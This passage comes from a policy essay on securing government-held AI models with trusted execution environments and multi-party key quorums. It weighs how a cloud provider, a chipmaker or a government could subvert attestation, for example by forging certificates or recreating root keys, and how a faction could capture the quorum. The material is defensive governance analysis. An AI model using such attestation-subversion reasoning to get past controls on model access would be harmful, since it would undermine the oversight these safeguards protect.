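The essay describes how a cloud company under such an order could tamper with the firmware, network and other equipment around a TEE. It argues that this tampering alone wouldn't break the TEE's protection, but that combining it with the chipmaker's secret keys would. Its author believes that Intel and AMD "almost certainly retain the root key material" for every processor they sell, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

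The public evidence doesn't settle whether Intel could recreate a processor's attestation key. Intel states that it removes all traces of one secret, the root seal key, after putting it into the processor. *Key Derivation*, a page of third-party technical documentation, reports that Intel keeps a different secret, the root provisioning key, in secure databases. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the provisioning key, and that the key certified for attestation derives from both secrets. If Intel does delete the root seal key, its database alone may not be enough to recreate the attestation key.

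Intel's TDX guide describes two ways to register a server. Under *direct registration*, Intel stores an encrypted copy of the keys that the server's processors share. Under *indirect registration*, Intel creates the certificate without storing the keys. The guide doesn't show that Intel could use the stored keys to forge an attestation, but a cautious owner can choose indirect registration.

Chipmakers sign the certificates that identify genuine chips, so a government could in principle order one to certify an attestation key that was never inside a chip, even if the chipmaker had kept no old keys. Key holders can guard against this by recording each approved chip's public key at installation, and again after any security update that changes it, and rejecting all other keys. This defense would fail if the chipmaker had kept the root keys and could use them to recreate an approved chip's secret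 key.

Spreading key holders across countries makes it harder for one government to force a release, but spreading servers across countries makes theft easier, because any government that could break into a server on its territory would get the whole model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions.

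### Who gains power over the state?

The lock could help because a leader couldn't start the model alone. The leader would have to persuade, replace or coerce the key holders, which takes time and gives someone a chance to warn a court, a legislature or the press. This is most valuable where those institutions can still act on a warning. It helps less where a leader can already jail judges, because that leader can jail key holders too.

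The case against it is that the same arrangement gives people outside the government a veto over its systems. Key holders might withhold a vote to win an unrelated political concession. A foreign chipmaker could stop supplying attestation data, either by its own choice or because its government ordered it to. If Intel did this to a foreign defense ministry, the ministry's stored attestation data would expire within 30 days. Its key service would then have to refuse new key releases or accept outdated data.

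The owner could let a large majority of key holders vote to accept expired data for a fixed period. This would keep approved servers running through a dispute with the chipmaker, at the risk of trusting a chip whose key someone had stolen in the meantime. The ministry would still need other holders to agree in an emergency.

The lock could also strengthen the group it was meant to restrain. If a faction gained control of the quorum, encryption would stop the legislature, the courts and others from using the model to investigate or resist that faction. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. A government that adopts the lock should therefore give oversight bodies their own approved instances, on servers that the executive doesn't run, before a crisis begins.
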